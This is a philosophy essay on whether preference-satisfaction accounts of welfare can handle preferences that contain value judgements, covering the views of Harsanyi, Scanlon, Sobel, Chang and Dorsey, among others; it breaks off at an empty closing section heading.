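# Whether preference-satisfaction accounts of welfare can handle evaluatively loaded preferences

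## What do preference-satisfaction accounts say, and when does a preference contain a value judgement?

According to a preference-satisfaction account of welfare in its simplest form, a person's life goes well for her to the extent that she gets what she prefers. Such accounts are common among economists and moral philosophers, though the philosophers more often speak of desire satisfaction or desire fulfilment. A desire is a favourable attitude (a "pro-attitude") to one thing, such as tea. A preference ranks one thing above another, such as tea above coffee. Most writers use the two words interchangeably, which does little harm until the strength of a desire or preference matters.

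Welfare, which philosophers also call well-being or prudential value, is only one kind of value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is good but not good *for* the painting. Similarly, a gift to charity may be morally good, and good for the people who receive it, but it may or may not be good for the giver. So an admirable life can go badly for the person who leads it. Welfare also doesn't settle what someone should choose all things considered. A woman who gives up a career she loves to nurse her father may have chosen rightly and still be worse off for it. Preferences can reflect a person's views on any of these matters, which causes much of the trouble with preference accounts.

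*What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* (Parfit 1984) sorts theories of welfare into three families. Hedonists hold that the best life for a person is the happiest one, desire theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils her desires, and objective list theorists hold that some things are good or bad for her whether or not she wants them. Desire theorists and list theorists can agree about many cases, including that being deceived is bad for a person, but they disagree about why. Desire theorists say it is bad for her because she does not want to be deceived, whereas list theorists say people want to avoid being deceived because it is bad for them.

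### The simple account

Preference-satisfaction accounts use "satisfaction" in a technical sense. Fumagalli (2025) explains in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that a preference counts as satisfied if the preferred state of affairs occurs, whether or not the person feels anything. Someone who wants her friends to be honest with her gets what she wants if they are honest, even when she isn't thinking about it. If they lie to her convincingly, her preference is not satisfied, however content she feels.

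Fumagalli also stresses that on these accounts satisfaction *constitutes* welfare, so getting the preferred thing is itself the benefit. A weaker view would treat preferences only as evidence of welfare, much as a doctor treats a patient's request for aspirin as a sign of a headache.

Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, states the account exactly enough to calculate with. He counts only basic desires, which are desires for things for their own sake. If I want to switch on the CD player only in order to hear a band, then hearing the band is what counts. Each satisfied basic desire is good for its owner in proportion to its intensity, each frustrated one is bad for her in the same proportion, and the welfare in a life is the total:

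*W* = (sum of the strengths of satisfied desires) − (sum of the strengths of frustrated desires)

Suppose Ana wants to play in an orchestra (strength 6), live by the sea (strength 4), and have her evenings free (strength 3). She joins an orchestra in a port town, and rehearsals fill her evenings. Her total is 6 + 4 − 3 = 7. If she had turned the post down and stayed in the town with her evenings free, her total would have been −6 + 4 + 3 = 1. The orchestra life is therefore better for her. As Parfit points out, the unit is arbitrary, so multiplying every strength by ten would not change which life scores higher.

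Heathwood also requires concurrence, meaning that the person must still want the thing while she has it. Fame that arrives after she has stopped caring about it therefore adds nothing to her welfare.

The sum also shows how something can be good in itself for a person but bad for them overall. Heathwood's example is a thirsty man beside a river that, unknown to him, is polluted. Drinking is good for him insofar as it satisfies a strong desire. But it also makes him ill, which frustrates many other desires that together outweigh the one he satisfied. A theorist who counts every desire the man actually has can therefore agree that he would be better off not drinking. To give a counterexample, critics have to show that getting what a person wants is worthless to them even with the consequences set aside.

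### Which preferences count

Many theorists would still rather not count mistaken preferences. Fumagalli distinguishes three versions of the account by which preferences they count. *Actual* preferences are the ones a person happens to have. *Informed* preferences are those she can form from accurate information and careful judgement about her options. *Ideal* preferences are those she would have with complete information and unlimited reasoning ability.

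In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia and asks for drug B because he believes it is the best treatment. Drug B is useless against his type of pneumonia, and drug A would cure him. Ron actually prefers B to A, but he would prefer A to B if he knew the medical facts, and Harsanyi thinks that welfare economics should use the second ranking. Harsanyi calls this the "informed" preference, although his definition requires all relevant information and full use of it, which comes closer to what Fumagalli calls ideal. Informed and ideal preferences are worth distinguishing because Ron could form an informed preference by talking to his doctor for ten minutes, while nobody ever forms a fully ideal one.

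Preference accounts also differ in how they get from individual preferences to the welfare of a whole life. Ana's total came from a *summative* account, which adds up satisfied desires and subtracts frustrated ones. A *global* account counts only preferences about one's life as a whole, or about some large part of it considered as a whole. Parfit illustrates the difference with a choice between fifty superb years and an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. Each day of the long life satisfies a few desires, so if it lasts long enough, its total exceeds that of the fifty years. Parfit does not believe this makes it the better life. He expects that he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he led, and he finds global accounts more plausible because they follow that preference.

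However, global preferences are more likely than daily wants to contain a value judgement, because it is hard to rank whole lives without some view about which lives are worth leading.

### Why people hold the view

The most important argument for desire accounts rests on the *resonance constraint*, the claim that what is good for a person must be something she can find attractive or care about. Its best-known statement is Peter Railton's from 1986, which allows that the person may need to be rational and aware before the thing appeals to her. To deny any such link, he wrote, would be to accept "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, similarly argues that it is hard to believe we benefit someone by giving her things that don't appeal to her and never will. Wanting something is about the clearest way of finding it attractive,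 so the constraint leads naturally to a desire account.

A related motive is respect for the person's own standpoint, which Harsanyi calls "preference autonomy". He held that the ultimate criterion in deciding what is good for someone "can only be his own wants and his own preferences". Defenders of the view can accept that friendship and knowledge are good for nearly everybody, because nearly everybody wants them. If a rare person has no interest in either, Heathwood thinks it at least as plausible that they do him no good as that they benefit him anyway.

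The view also handles well a famous objection to hedonism, Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine would give a person any experiences she liked for the rest of her life, without her knowing that they were illusions. A woman who wants to write a great novel does not get what she wants by hallucinating that she has written one. A desire theorist can therefore explain what she would miss, which is harder for a hedonist who counts only how experiences feel.

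Preference-satisfaction accounts also promised to make welfare easier to measure. Pleasure is private and amounts of it are hard to compare, but choices are public, and economists hoped to infer preferences from them. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, remarks that making welfare easier to measure is no indication that a theory is true. That seems right, but ease of measurement does explain much of the view's history.

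### From Sidgwick to Harsanyi

Thomas Hobbes wrote in 1651 that whatever a man desires is what he calls good. In *Methods of Ethics*, the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick gave this idea what may be its first thorough examination. He argued that what a person desires is only her *apparent* good, since it may prove a "Dead Sea apple" that turns to ashes in the eating. He revised the definition in stages, until a person's good on the whole became what she would now desire if she accurately foresaw, and vividly imagined, all the consequences of every course open to her. Sidgwick noticed that this definition has the attraction of appealing only to facts, actual or hypothetical, and that it "does not introduce any judgment of value".

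Sidgwick then declined to adopt this formula. He thought it closer to common sense to identify a person's good with what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason, a definition that reintroduces a standard for desires. Parfit observes that people who quote the formula seldom notice that Sidgwick rejected it.

In the 1870s, the economist William Stanley Jevons still understood utility as a balance of pleasure over pain. A.C. Pigou, writing in 1920, also held that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he proposed to measure it in money, using people's desires as an indicator. Vilfredo Pareto had by then argued that nobody could accurately measure quantities of pleasure, so social scientists should use only rankings. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), this argument made preference the basic notion instead of pleasure. John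 Hicks and Roy Allen developed it further in 1934. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind, but most economists did not go that far.

Later welfare economists dropped Pigou's assumption that states of mind were what ultimately mattered, and came to treat preference satisfaction as welfare itself. Harsanyi did too, but he used informed preferences, while most of his colleagues used actual ones. Few philosophers today would count all of a person's preferences toward their welfare.

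### Three things "preference" can mean

This history left the word "preference" with more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) starts with the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, she finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant, and she judges that tea would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these is the desire and which merely tend to accompany it. On action-based theories, to want tea is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will get it. On pleasure-based theories, it is to be disposed to enjoy the apparent prospect of tea and dislike its absence. On good-based theories, it is to believe that tea is good, or for tea to appear good. So a preference can be a disposition to choose, a felt attraction or a value judgement.

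All three point towards the kettle in Nora's case, but they differ in Harsanyi's example of Jack, a heavy smoker. After much soul-searching, Jack decides that the pleasure of smoking is not worth the risk and that he should quit, so he goes to a doctor for help. Then the urge comes and he lights up, as he nearly always does. His desire to smoke is more effective than his desire to quit, since he acts on it, and it may well be more intense. But if asked which desire he would rather have satisfied, Jack would say the desire to quit. Harsanyi counts only this last ranking as Jack's preference.

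The same ambiguity affects the formula for welfare, because the formula needs a strength for each desire. Suppose Jack gets through one day without a cigarette. If strength is felt intensity, with the craving at 8 and the wish to quit at 3, the day scores 3 − 8 = −5. But Jack ranks the wish to quit above the craving, so measuring strength by his ranking makes the same day's score positive. Measuring strength by choice raises a further problem, because what someone would pick first, second and third gives only an order, with no quantities to add up. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found ways to build numerical scales from preferences, but these scales still do not measure how much any option appeals to the person.

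The version of the good-based theory that equates desire with belief implies that every preference contains a value judgement. That looks too strong, because rats want to get away from cats and do not seem to have any idea of goodness. On an action-based theory, a desire need not contain a judgement, though a judgement may have produced it.

Harsanyi gives a more useful answer by dividing preferences into unreasoned and reasoned ones. Unreasoned preferences come from drives, habit and conditioning. A man might drink coffee every morning because he has always found it satisfying, or dislike a stranger whose accent reminds him of a bad teacher, without judging coffee or the stranger to be good or bad. Reasoned preferences rest on beliefs about what the alternatives are like and a view about which of their features are desirable. They are often *evaluatively loaded*, meaning that they rest on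 or express a judgement that their object is good, right, worthwhile or good for oneself. A rough test is whether the preference would survive without the judgement, as the coffee drinker's would.

### Three kinds of evaluative load

The judgement can concern different things, and everyday life supplies examples of each.

- *One's own good.* A smoker wants to get through the day without a cigarette because he knows that smoking causes cancer. If he learned that he had only a month to live, he might well stop wanting to abstain.
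- *Morality or another ideal.* Two friends are down to the last slice of pizza and both crave it. One pretends to be full, because she thinks that leaving it to the other is the right and selfless thing to do. Following the philosopher Robert Adams, writers call preferences of this sort *idealistic*.
- *The worth of the object.* A woman picks one concert over another because she thinks the music is finer. She need not think that it will do her good, or that she has any duty to go.

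Sorting these judgements matters because they raise different problems. A person who wants something because it would be good for her seems to assume that there is already a fact about what is good for her, which her preference can get right or wrong. The friend who gives up the slice is not aiming at her own good, so it is odd to conclude that satisfying her preference advances it. In the concert-goer's case, a critic can say that the quality of the music explains what she gains, and that her preference only led her to attend.

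Preference theorists can accept that preferences contain value judgements, because they can record a judgement without sharing it. The woman's belief that this music is finer is a fact about her psychology, and Parfit describes desire-based accounts of self-interest as purely descriptive in this sense. Loaded preferences are therefore consistent with the account, but they raise a difficulty about explanation, which has two parts.

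When a value judgement backs a preference, the judgement or its object, rather than the satisfaction, may explain the benefit. People want to write a great novel because they think doing so is good apart from satisfying their desire. If so, satisfaction seems to be a by-product of getting something already worth having. When no credible judgement backs the preference, it may be hard to see any benefit. Harsanyi mentions people who wash their hands extremely often under a nearly irresistible compulsion, and he refuses to count this as a real preference. John Rawls imagined a man whose one aim is to count blades of grass, and many readers doubt that a day of successful counting does him any good. A defender who considers only preferences without such judgements, to show that wanting matters by itself, is left with the preferences whose satisfaction looks least like a benefit.

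## If we want things because we judge them good, does the wanting add anything?

### Two models of desire and value

Suppose a woman writes the great novel she wanted to write, and her life goes better for it. Perhaps the novel was worth writing all along, and she wanted to write it because she saw that. Or perhaps writing it was good for her because she wanted to write it.

Griffin (2012), in *Against the taste model*, calls these two explanations the *perception model* and the *taste model*. On the perception model, we desire something because we judge it to be valuable, so it is "desired because valuable". On the taste model, our biology and psychology lead us to desire certain objects, which become "valuable because desired". The models also explain preferences differently. On the perception model, the woman who picks the concert with the finer music ranks the concerts by quality and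 then prefers the better one. On the taste model, she has no earlier ranking and simply wants to hear one more than the other.

A preference-satisfaction account needs something like the taste model, at least for welfare, but it can still allow that judgements produce desires. The novelist may want to write her book only because she thinks it worthwhile, and the wanting may still be what makes the book good *for her*. To refute the account, critics need an argument from what causes her desire to a conclusion about what makes the book good for her.

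In *Contra el modelo del gusto*, the Spanish version of the chapter, Griffin traces the taste model to David Hume, who applied it to every kind of value. Immanuel Kant rejected it for morality but kept it for happiness, because what makes people happy depends on their particular inclinations. Griffin finds the same division in Rawls. A philosopher can therefore think that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone wants and also that a person's own good depends on her wants, though Griffin doubts even the claim about a person's own good.

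He begins with the fact that people often get what they want and find themselves no better off. The usual remedy is to count only "rational" desires, but he thinks this fails whatever the word means. Suppose a desire is rational if the person forms it by properly appreciating what its object is like. Then much more depends on her appreciation of the object and much less on the bare fact that she wants it, so it is hard to see what the desire does that it wouldn't also do on the perception model.

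Richard Brandt proposed a more modest test: a desire is rational if it survives exposure to facts and logic. This keeps value judgements out of the definition, but it counts as rational some desires that seem to do people little good. Griffin imagines that he always wants to be the centre of attention. He knows that this offends people, has spent fifteen years in psychoanalysis contemplating it, and makes no logical mistake, yet the desire remains. Getting the attention might spare him some frustration, but he finds it hard to accept that it must make his life better.

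A more ambitious argument concerns what we can understand as valuable at all. One evening Griffin wants to walk home without stepping on a crack in the pavement. Doing so may amuse him or relieve his boredom, and anybody can see the value of amusement. But if he sets those aside, the mere fact that he wants to avoid the cracks gives him no grounds for calling it valuable. He concludes that to see something as good for a person is to see it as an instance of something that any normal human being could recognise as good. (Donald Bruckner has proposed a weaker condition, that the person be able to say what she sees in the thing.)

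Griffin turns for support to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Donald Davidson, who thought that people can understand one another's language only against a background of shared aims and concerns. He admits that this shows at most that we must share some basic values. A desire theorist can reply that what we share is a set of desires, and that a person with one odd desire among many ordinary ones is still intelligible. The case of the man who craves attention seems to deserve more weight than the argument from language.

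Griffin doesn't adopt the perception model instead. He allows that perhaps neither value nor desire comes first, and that Hume may have separated reason from desire too strictly.

### Learning French

Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, turned the same suspicion into a more exact argument. He asks us to suppose that if he fully appreciated how his life would change if he spoke French well, he would strongly want to learn it. In that case he probably has a reason to learn French, and learning it would probably be good for him. But he doubts that the desire has anything to do with either. The argument has five steps:

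1. If Scanlon fully appreciated what speaking French would be like, he would want to learn it.
2. He would want to learn it because of the enjoyment and other benefits, so the desire would be a response to them.
3. The enjoyment and other benefits give him his reason to learn French, and the desire gives him no further reason.
4. Whatever makes something good for a person also gives her a reason to pursue it.
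5. So the enjoyment and other benefits make learning French good for him, and the satisfaction of the desire does not.

Scanlon's example works especially well because the desire is hypothetical. He doesn't have it yet, and it is hard to believe that a desire he lacks is what would make French good for him. The argument is therefore strongest against accounts that count the preferences a person *would* have with better information. Against accounts that count actual desires, he needs the general claim that a person's desires hardly ever give her reasons to act. He supports this claim by appealing to the person's own point of view. Someone asked why she is learning French will talk about the films and the conversation, and will rarely mention that she wants to learn it.

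Tanyi (2011), in *Sobel on Pleasure, Reason, and Desire*, states the general argument in two premises, that we desire things for reasons and that a desire passes on those reasons without adding to them. Suppose Maya wants a job because it offers better pay and shorter hours. If she lists the pay, the hours and her desire for the job as points in its favour, she seems to count the pay and the hours twice.

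However, what a person thinks about when she acts need not be what benefits her. A tennis player thinks about winning the point, but the exercise may benefit her more than the win. So even if Maya never considers her own desire when she chooses, satisfying it might still be part of what makes the job good for her. Scanlon can resist this only by relying on step 4, the claim that whatever makes something good for a person gives her a reason to pursue it. That claim is plausible, but the argument depends on it much more than the French example suggests.

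### What having an aim adds

Scanlon still allows that a person's attitudes can affect her welfare. He thinks that desire theories get much of their appeal from a related idea, that success in one's *rational aims* makes one's life better. On a broad reading, a person's rational aims include all those she would have good reason to adopt. Scanlon prefers a narrow reading, on which they are aims she actually has, provided that nothing about them gives her good reason to revise or abandon them.

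On the narrow reading, a person's attitude still makes a difference to her welfare. A life has room for only a few of the things worth doing, so a large part of living well is choosing among them. Beekeeping and the history of Byzantium may be equally worthwhile, but once a woman has made beekeeping one of her aims, success with bees matters to how her life goes in a way that a discovery about Byzantium does not. A person can also have an aim without ever deciding on it. Scanlon gives the example of wanting to be a good son.

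This account also avoids some awkward results of the simple desire theory. Someone who wants a distant star to have a certain chemical composition hardly benefits if it does, but an astronomer who has devoted her life to a theory that depends on the star's composition may. Past aims can count too. Scanlon considers a man who gives years to a political movement and then joins an opposing group. Which group's success would be better for him depends on whether each cause was worthwhile, how much time and effort he gave it, and how much he contributed. Heathwood's requirement that a person still want the thing when she gets it would exclude the earlier cause.

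Scanlon doesn't claim that fulfilling a rational aim always makes a life better. If it did, everyone would be well advised to take up as many easy, harmless aims as possible, which he thinks absurd.

### Changing only the desire

To test whether wanting adds anything, we can keep the merits of the object the same and change only the desire. Suppose two sisters, Ines and Rosa, both become fluent in French, and each can now have the same job in Lyon and the same conversations. Ines always wanted to learn French. Rosa wanted to learn Portuguese, which had just as much to offer her, but only the French class had places left. If we think things went better for Ines, we are probably imagining that Rosa enjoyed her classes less, and Scanlon already counts enjoyment among the benefits of French. The comparison is fair only if both sisters enjoyed learning French equally, and then the difference between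 them looks much smaller.

A better test would use a benefit that neither person experiences. Suppose two botanists spend thirty equally pleasant years cataloguing the mosses of an island, and both die before anyone can check the results. Vera's main aim in her working life was to produce an accurate catalogue. Paul worked just as hard, but for the salary and the sea air. The catalogue turns out to be accurate. That seems to matter to how well Vera's life went, but hardly at all to how well Paul's did.

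Suppose Vera had instead spent those thirty years counting blades of grass in city squares, with the same devotion and pleasure, and that her count was right. The table shows how much the accuracy of the work adds to each life, apart from any enjoyment, on three views of what matters.

| View | Vera's mosses | Paul's mosses | Vera's grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the desire matters | A lot | Little or nothing | A lot |
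| Only the merits of the object matter | A lot | A lot | Nothing |
| Both matter, as Scanlon holds for aims | A lot | Little or nothing | Nothing |

The difference between Vera and Paul counts against the view that only the object's merits matter, so if the example is convincing, wanting does add something. A pure desire account and Scanlon's have different implications for the grass case. People's intuitions about that case vary, though many would side with Scanlon.

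The example also suggests what is wrong with the charge of double counting. Maya would be wrong to list her desire for the job as a further merit alongside the pay and the hours. But her desire might affect how much those merits benefit her without being a merit itself, just as an exchange rate affects what a sum of money is worth abroad without adding to the sum. A worthwhile catalogue does little for Paul because he doesn't care about it, and on Scanlon's view a worthless catalogue does little for Vera even though she cares about it.

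A critic could object that Vera has much more than a desire, because her aim shaped thirty years of work, and that a woman who merely hoped someone would catalogue the mosses would gain nothing when they did. This objection is fair, and it suggests that preference theorists should give most weight to the preferences people have built their lives around. That would move them some way towards Parfit's global accounts.

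### Matters of taste

The claim that wanting adds nothing is hardest to believe when the options have no relevant merits apart from someone's reaction to them. One person has more reason to order chocolate ice cream and another to order strawberry, though neither flavour is better in itself. Sobel (2005), in *Pain for Objectivists*, argues that critics of desire cannot explain such cases. His examples include tastes, smells, textures, simple sounds, colours and patterns.

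Scanlon's obvious answer is that each person should order the flavour she will enjoy. Sobel replies that this depends on what enjoyment is. On one view, an experience is pleasant if, while having it, the person wants it for the way it feels. Then an appeal to enjoyment is also an appeal to desire. On another view, pleasure is a distinctive sensation, like pins and needles. But then someone could fail to like this sensation, and it is hard to see why she would have any reason to seek it. Telling her that she does would be like telling everyone to prefer chocolate because it is the superior flavour, which Sobel says most of us would do only as a joke.

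In a reply that Sobel quotes, Scanlon agreed that an experience is probably pleasant only if the person desires it while it lasts. But he argued that the reason comes from the whole experience, which includes both having the sensation and wanting it. The desire helps to make the experience what it is, and the quality of the experience gives the reason.

Sobel answers by keeping the sensation the same and varying only the liking. Suppose a woman likes the taste of liquorice at noon and is tired of it by evening. If her liking has no effect on how liquorice tastes, the sensation is the same at both times, yet her reason to eat it has gone, so the sensation alone cannot have been the source of that reason. Suppose instead that liking the taste changes how the experience feels. If she must like this altered feel for it to count as pleasure, the original problem returns. If she need not, an experience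 she dislikes could count as pleasure and give her a reason to seek it.

Tanyi thinks Sobel's picture of pleasure as a sensation is too crude. He draws on the philosophers Leonard Katz and Murat Aydede, who describe pleasure as a feeling of liking, unlike a sensation such as pins and needles. On Katz's view, this liking need not have an object, as in a diffuse good mood, whereas a desire is always for something. Tanyi also cites work by the neuroscientist Kent Berridge that suggests liking and wanting depend on different systems in the brain. If this is right, pleasure can give us reasons because of how it feels, and we don't need desire to explain them.

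Tanyi's reply may save the claim that *desires* don't give reasons, but it helps the perception model less. Whether we call the attitude liking or wanting, the liquorice is good for the woman because of her response to it, not because she detected some independent merit in it. The reply also creates a problem for preference accounts. If liking matters and wanting doesn't, a person could get what she prefers in a matter of taste and gain nothing, because she turns out not to like it.

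Sobel's argument has a limited range because his examples are preferences like the one for chocolate, which don't depend on judging the thing worthwhile. They show that an attitude can sometimes do the explaining, which refutes the claim that it never can. But they leave open whether wanting also matters when someone wants to write a novel because she thinks it worthwhile.

### Feeling like it

Chang, in *Can Desires Provide Reasons for Action?*, tries to extend the point beyond ice cream. She starts from two admissions by her opponents. Joseph Raz, who also thinks that desires don't generally give reasons, says that someone who wants a banana but takes a pear, when either would do, acts irrationally. Scanlon grants that when he takes one route to his office and not another just because he feels like it, that feeling may seem to give him a reason.

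Both philosophers treat these as odd exceptions, but Chang thinks they show that wanting something can itself give a reason to choose it. The pear and the banana have equal merits, so a belief about their merits can't explain why it makes sense to take the banana, but the person's attraction to it can. If feeling like something can give a reason in this case, Chang sees no reason why it couldn't do so when the object is more important.

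Chang's account depends on what she calls *affective desires*, in which a person feels drawn to something without necessarily thinking there is any reason to have it. She sometimes wants to turn a cartwheel while walking down the street because the idea appeals to her. A diabetic may be attracted to a piece of chocolate cake although he knows that he dislikes the taste and that a single bite would kill him. A small child can want mashed carrots without having the concept of a reason. These examples count against the premise that we desire everything for reasons. Chang also distinguishes affective desires, which are attitudes towards something such as turning a cartwheel, from urges such as hunger, which are feelings that aren't about anything in particular.

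Chang's view is a hybrid, on which some reasons come from the value of things and others from affective desires. She agrees with Scanlon about desires that consist in something's features repeatedly striking a person as reasons to pursue it. If someone knows she doesn't need a new computer, Chang thinks its continuing to seem worth buying gives her no reason to buy it. Evaluatively loaded preferences often resemble this case, so Chang's argument applies to them only to the extent that they include some attraction as well as the judgement. A novelist who loves her work and thinks it worthwhile has an affective desire that could give her a reason, but a man who thinks he ought to see the Rembrandts and feels no pull towards them does not.

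The pear and banana example doesn't show how much an attraction counts, since even a weak reason can break a tie. Someone could accept everything Chang says about the fruit and still think attraction contributes little to the value of a career or a marriage. That view seems to give attraction less weight than it has in ordinary experience, but the example doesn't rule it out.

### Benefits without reasons from desire

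Heathwood, in *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare*, sets out the case for thinking that desires give reasons. That case includes Bernard Williams's argument that a reason must be able to explain why a person acts, and that a consideration with no link to her desires could not do so. Heathwood also sets out what may be the strongest objection, that desires are arbitrary. If we keep asking someone why she wants a thing, she will eventually mention something she wants for its own sake. If she has no reason for wanting that, it is unclear why her wanting it should give her a reason to act.

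Heathwood argues that a desire theorist about welfare need not win this argument. He thinks three claims can all be true: welfare gives people reasons, welfare is a matter of desire, and desires never give reasons in the disputed sense. They are consistent if the reason comes from the benefit, and the benefit consists in wanting something and getting it. Suppose a father buys his daughter a telescope because having it will be good for her. It may be good for her partly because she will want it when she has it. But he acts for the sake of her good, and her desire is part of that good.

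This challenges the step in Scanlon's argument that connects welfare with reasons. He assumed that whatever makes something good for a person gives her a reason to pursue it. But the daughter's wanting the telescope might help make it good for her without itself giving anyone a reason. Scanlon can hardly object to this in principle, because he later said much the same about pleasure, where a sensation and a desire for it together make up something worth having.

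Unlike the arguments from taste and attraction, Heathwood's applies to every desire, whether or not it rests on a value judgement. But it only defends desire accounts of welfare, by showing that such an account could be true even if desires give no reasons. To show that satisfying a loaded preference is a benefit, a desire theorist still needs cases like Vera's, in which the benefit seems to depend on the person's attitude.

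### Letting the judgement do the work

Someone who accepts that the judgement comes first might give it the role that others gave to desire. Dale Dorsey defends a view of this kind, *judgement subjectivism*, on which something is good for a person because she would, in suitable conditions, believe it good for her. Kelley (2021) explains and attacks this view in *The Welfare-Nihilist Arguments Against Judgment Subjectivism*.

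Dorsey starts from the resonance constraint and argues that mere desire doesn't meet it. A recovering addict may crave a drug without valuing taking it, and calling the drug good for her would alienate her from her own good. Dorsey concludes that welfare must depend on what a person *values*. He then argues that valuing something, in the way that matters for welfare, is believing it good for oneself.

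Kelley describes two cases that require a qualification. One person believes that being a philosopher is good for her, but does not believe this about reading, writing and teaching, which make up a philosopher's daily work. Another believes that being a philosopher is good for her because she expects fame and fortune. Dorsey therefore counts only the beliefs a person would still hold if her beliefs about her own good were coherent and she had fully considered what the thing might be like.

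Dorsey's theory uses only value judgements about one's own good. The friend who gives up the last slice of pizza believes that this is right, and the concert-goer believes that she is hearing fine music. Neither belief is about the believer's own good, so on this theory neither makes anything good for her.

### The circle

If we leave out the conditions about coherence and full consideration, the theory is:

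*x* is good for *S* if and only if *S* would believe that *x* is good for *S*.

The phrase "good for *S*" appears on both sides, so the belief that explains her welfare is itself a belief about her welfare. If we try to spell out what she believes by using the theory as a definition, we get:

*x* is good for *S* if and only if *S* would believe that *S* would believe that *S* would believe ...

and so on without end. Imagine a restaurant in which the soup of the day is, by definition, whatever the chef believes to be the soup of the day. The chef has no way to form the belief, because nobody has told him what he would be believing.

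Dorsey is aware of this sort of difficulty. According to a summary on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, his 2012 chapter *A Puzzle for Constructivism and How to Solve It* concerns views that explain the truth of value judgements by appeal to other value judgements. Explaining what the judgements *mean* in the same way would be circular, so a natural way out is to separate the meaning of a welfare judgement from what makes it true.

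Dorsey's notion of *kinship*, as Kelley describes it, could supply the meaning. Kinship is the favourable relation that something stands in to a creature when it is good for that creature. Valuing creates this relation in creatures that can value things, but something else may create it in other creatures, such as dogs. So when a woman believes that philosophy is good for her, she believes that philosophy stands in this relation to her. The content of her belief doesn't mention belief, so the regress stops.

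This deals with the circle in the definition, but a related problem remains. Suppose that Leila is wondering whether playing the cello is good for her. Her beliefs about her own good are coherent, and she has fully considered what playing the cello is like, so she meets Dorsey's conditions. She notes that she enjoys it and that it has brought her friends. On judgement subjectivism, these facts matter only by influencing whether she believes that playing the cello is good for her. She will be right whether she concludes that it is or that it isn't, so she has nothing to find out while she is making up her mind.

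Moreover, if Leila decides that the cello is good for her *because* she enjoys it, the theory implies that she has the wrong explanation, since her belief is what makes it good. Scanlon's challenge is stronger here than it was against desire theories. A person who judges that something is good for her usually has grounds for the judgement, and these grounds seem to explain the benefit better than the judgement does. A person who wants chocolate makes no such claim about why it is good for her, so a desire theory doesn't have to contradict her.

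Judgements about one's own judgements cause further trouble. Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, describes a man called Pythagoras who has had nine welfare judgements satisfied. He also judges, in effect, that it is good for him to have fewer than ten satisfied in his life. This judgement, Ten, seems to be satisfied as well. But that brings the total to ten, so Ten is not satisfied, and the total goes back to nine. If everything else in his life balances out, we can't use judgement subjectivism to determine whether his life is good, bad or neutral for him. Requiring coherence doesn't obviously help, since Ten need not conflict with any of his other beliefs about his good.

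The subject is still under discussion. *The Circularity of Welfare Judgements* (Wiland 2025), in the *Journal of Ethics*, is devoted to it.

### People who make no welfare judgements

Other critics set the circularity aside and look for people whose lives go well or badly even though they have no beliefs about what is good for them. Eden Lin points to newborn babies. As Kelley reports the argument, a newborn likes some things, dislikes others, and can clearly do well or badly, but she surely has no belief that anything is good for her.

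A defender could say that judgement subjectivism applies only to adults. Lin replies with the case of a baby who is doing well because she has much more pleasure than pain. She grows up and becomes able to form beliefs about her own good, but doesn't form any. If the adult theory now applies to her, her welfare falls to zero, although her life contains just as much pleasure as before. Dorsey answers that the change is less mysterious than it looks, because what creates kinship differs between creatures that can value things and creatures that can't. But it is still odd that gaining an ability should cancel all the benefits she was already getting.

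Kelley's own example concerns adults who have the ability and have used it. A *welfare nihilist* believes that nothing is good or bad for anyone. Felicity becomes one in graduate school, after a seminar on the metaphysics of value. She has a happy marriage, children who love her, a successful career and many friends, and she plays the piano expertly. She dies painlessly at eighty-five with her family around her. Mallory also becomes a welfare nihilist after a similar seminar, but she spends the rest of her life in a secret prison, where her captors torture her every day.

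Kelley draws three conclusions from judgement subjectivism. Nothing that happened to Felicity after the seminar was good for her, because she wouldn't believe it was. Nothing that happened to Mallory was bad for her, if we assume that a thing is bad for someone when she would believe it bad for her. And the rest of Felicity's life was no better for her than the rest of Mallory's life was for Mallory, since both had zero value. He thinks all three are plainly false, and it is hard to disagree. As he remarks, nobody can escape the harm of torture by becoming convinced of a philosophical theory.

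A defender might try to amend the suitable conditions to require that Felicity have true beliefs about whether anything can be good for people. But then there would have to be a truth about this before she judged it, which the theory denies. Kelley's cases also reverse the experiment with Vera and Paul, in which only the wanting varied. Felicity's welfare judgements disappear after the seminar, but her desires and enjoyments can stay the same, and her welfare doesn't seem to change. So we have some reason to think that the wanting matters, but little reason to think that the judging does.

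Other subjectivist theories also have trouble explaining harm. Pallies (2025), in *A Hedonic Subjectivism*, notes that subjectivists disagree about whether someone who hates cats benefits from *not* having one or, on a newer proposal, is harmed by having one. The newer proposal seems to fit Mallory better, because her situation is terrible and not merely short of benefits. But it requires a negative attitude. On Dorsey's theory, the natural candidate is a belief that something is bad for her, and Mallory has no such belief.

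The philosopher Alan Goldman reinterprets these cases by treating desire as a cluster concept. A typical desire has several components, including implicit evaluative judgements, but some components can be missing. Felicity says that nothing is good for her, but her delight in her children may include an implicit judgement that something is. On this reading, she has conflicting values rather than none. Goldman adds that when explicit judgements are absent or oppose the rest of a desire, what is good for a person depends on the components connected with her most central rational desires.

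This explains why Felicity does well, but it gives her desires priority over her stated judgement, so it helps a desire theorist more than it helps Dorsey. Goldman's view that judging is usually part of wanting also complicates the question of whether wanting adds anything to judging. The question becomes whether the other parts of wanting, such as feeling drawn to something and being disposed to pursue it, affect welfare, and Felicity's life suggests that they do.

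### Why belief is the wrong attitude

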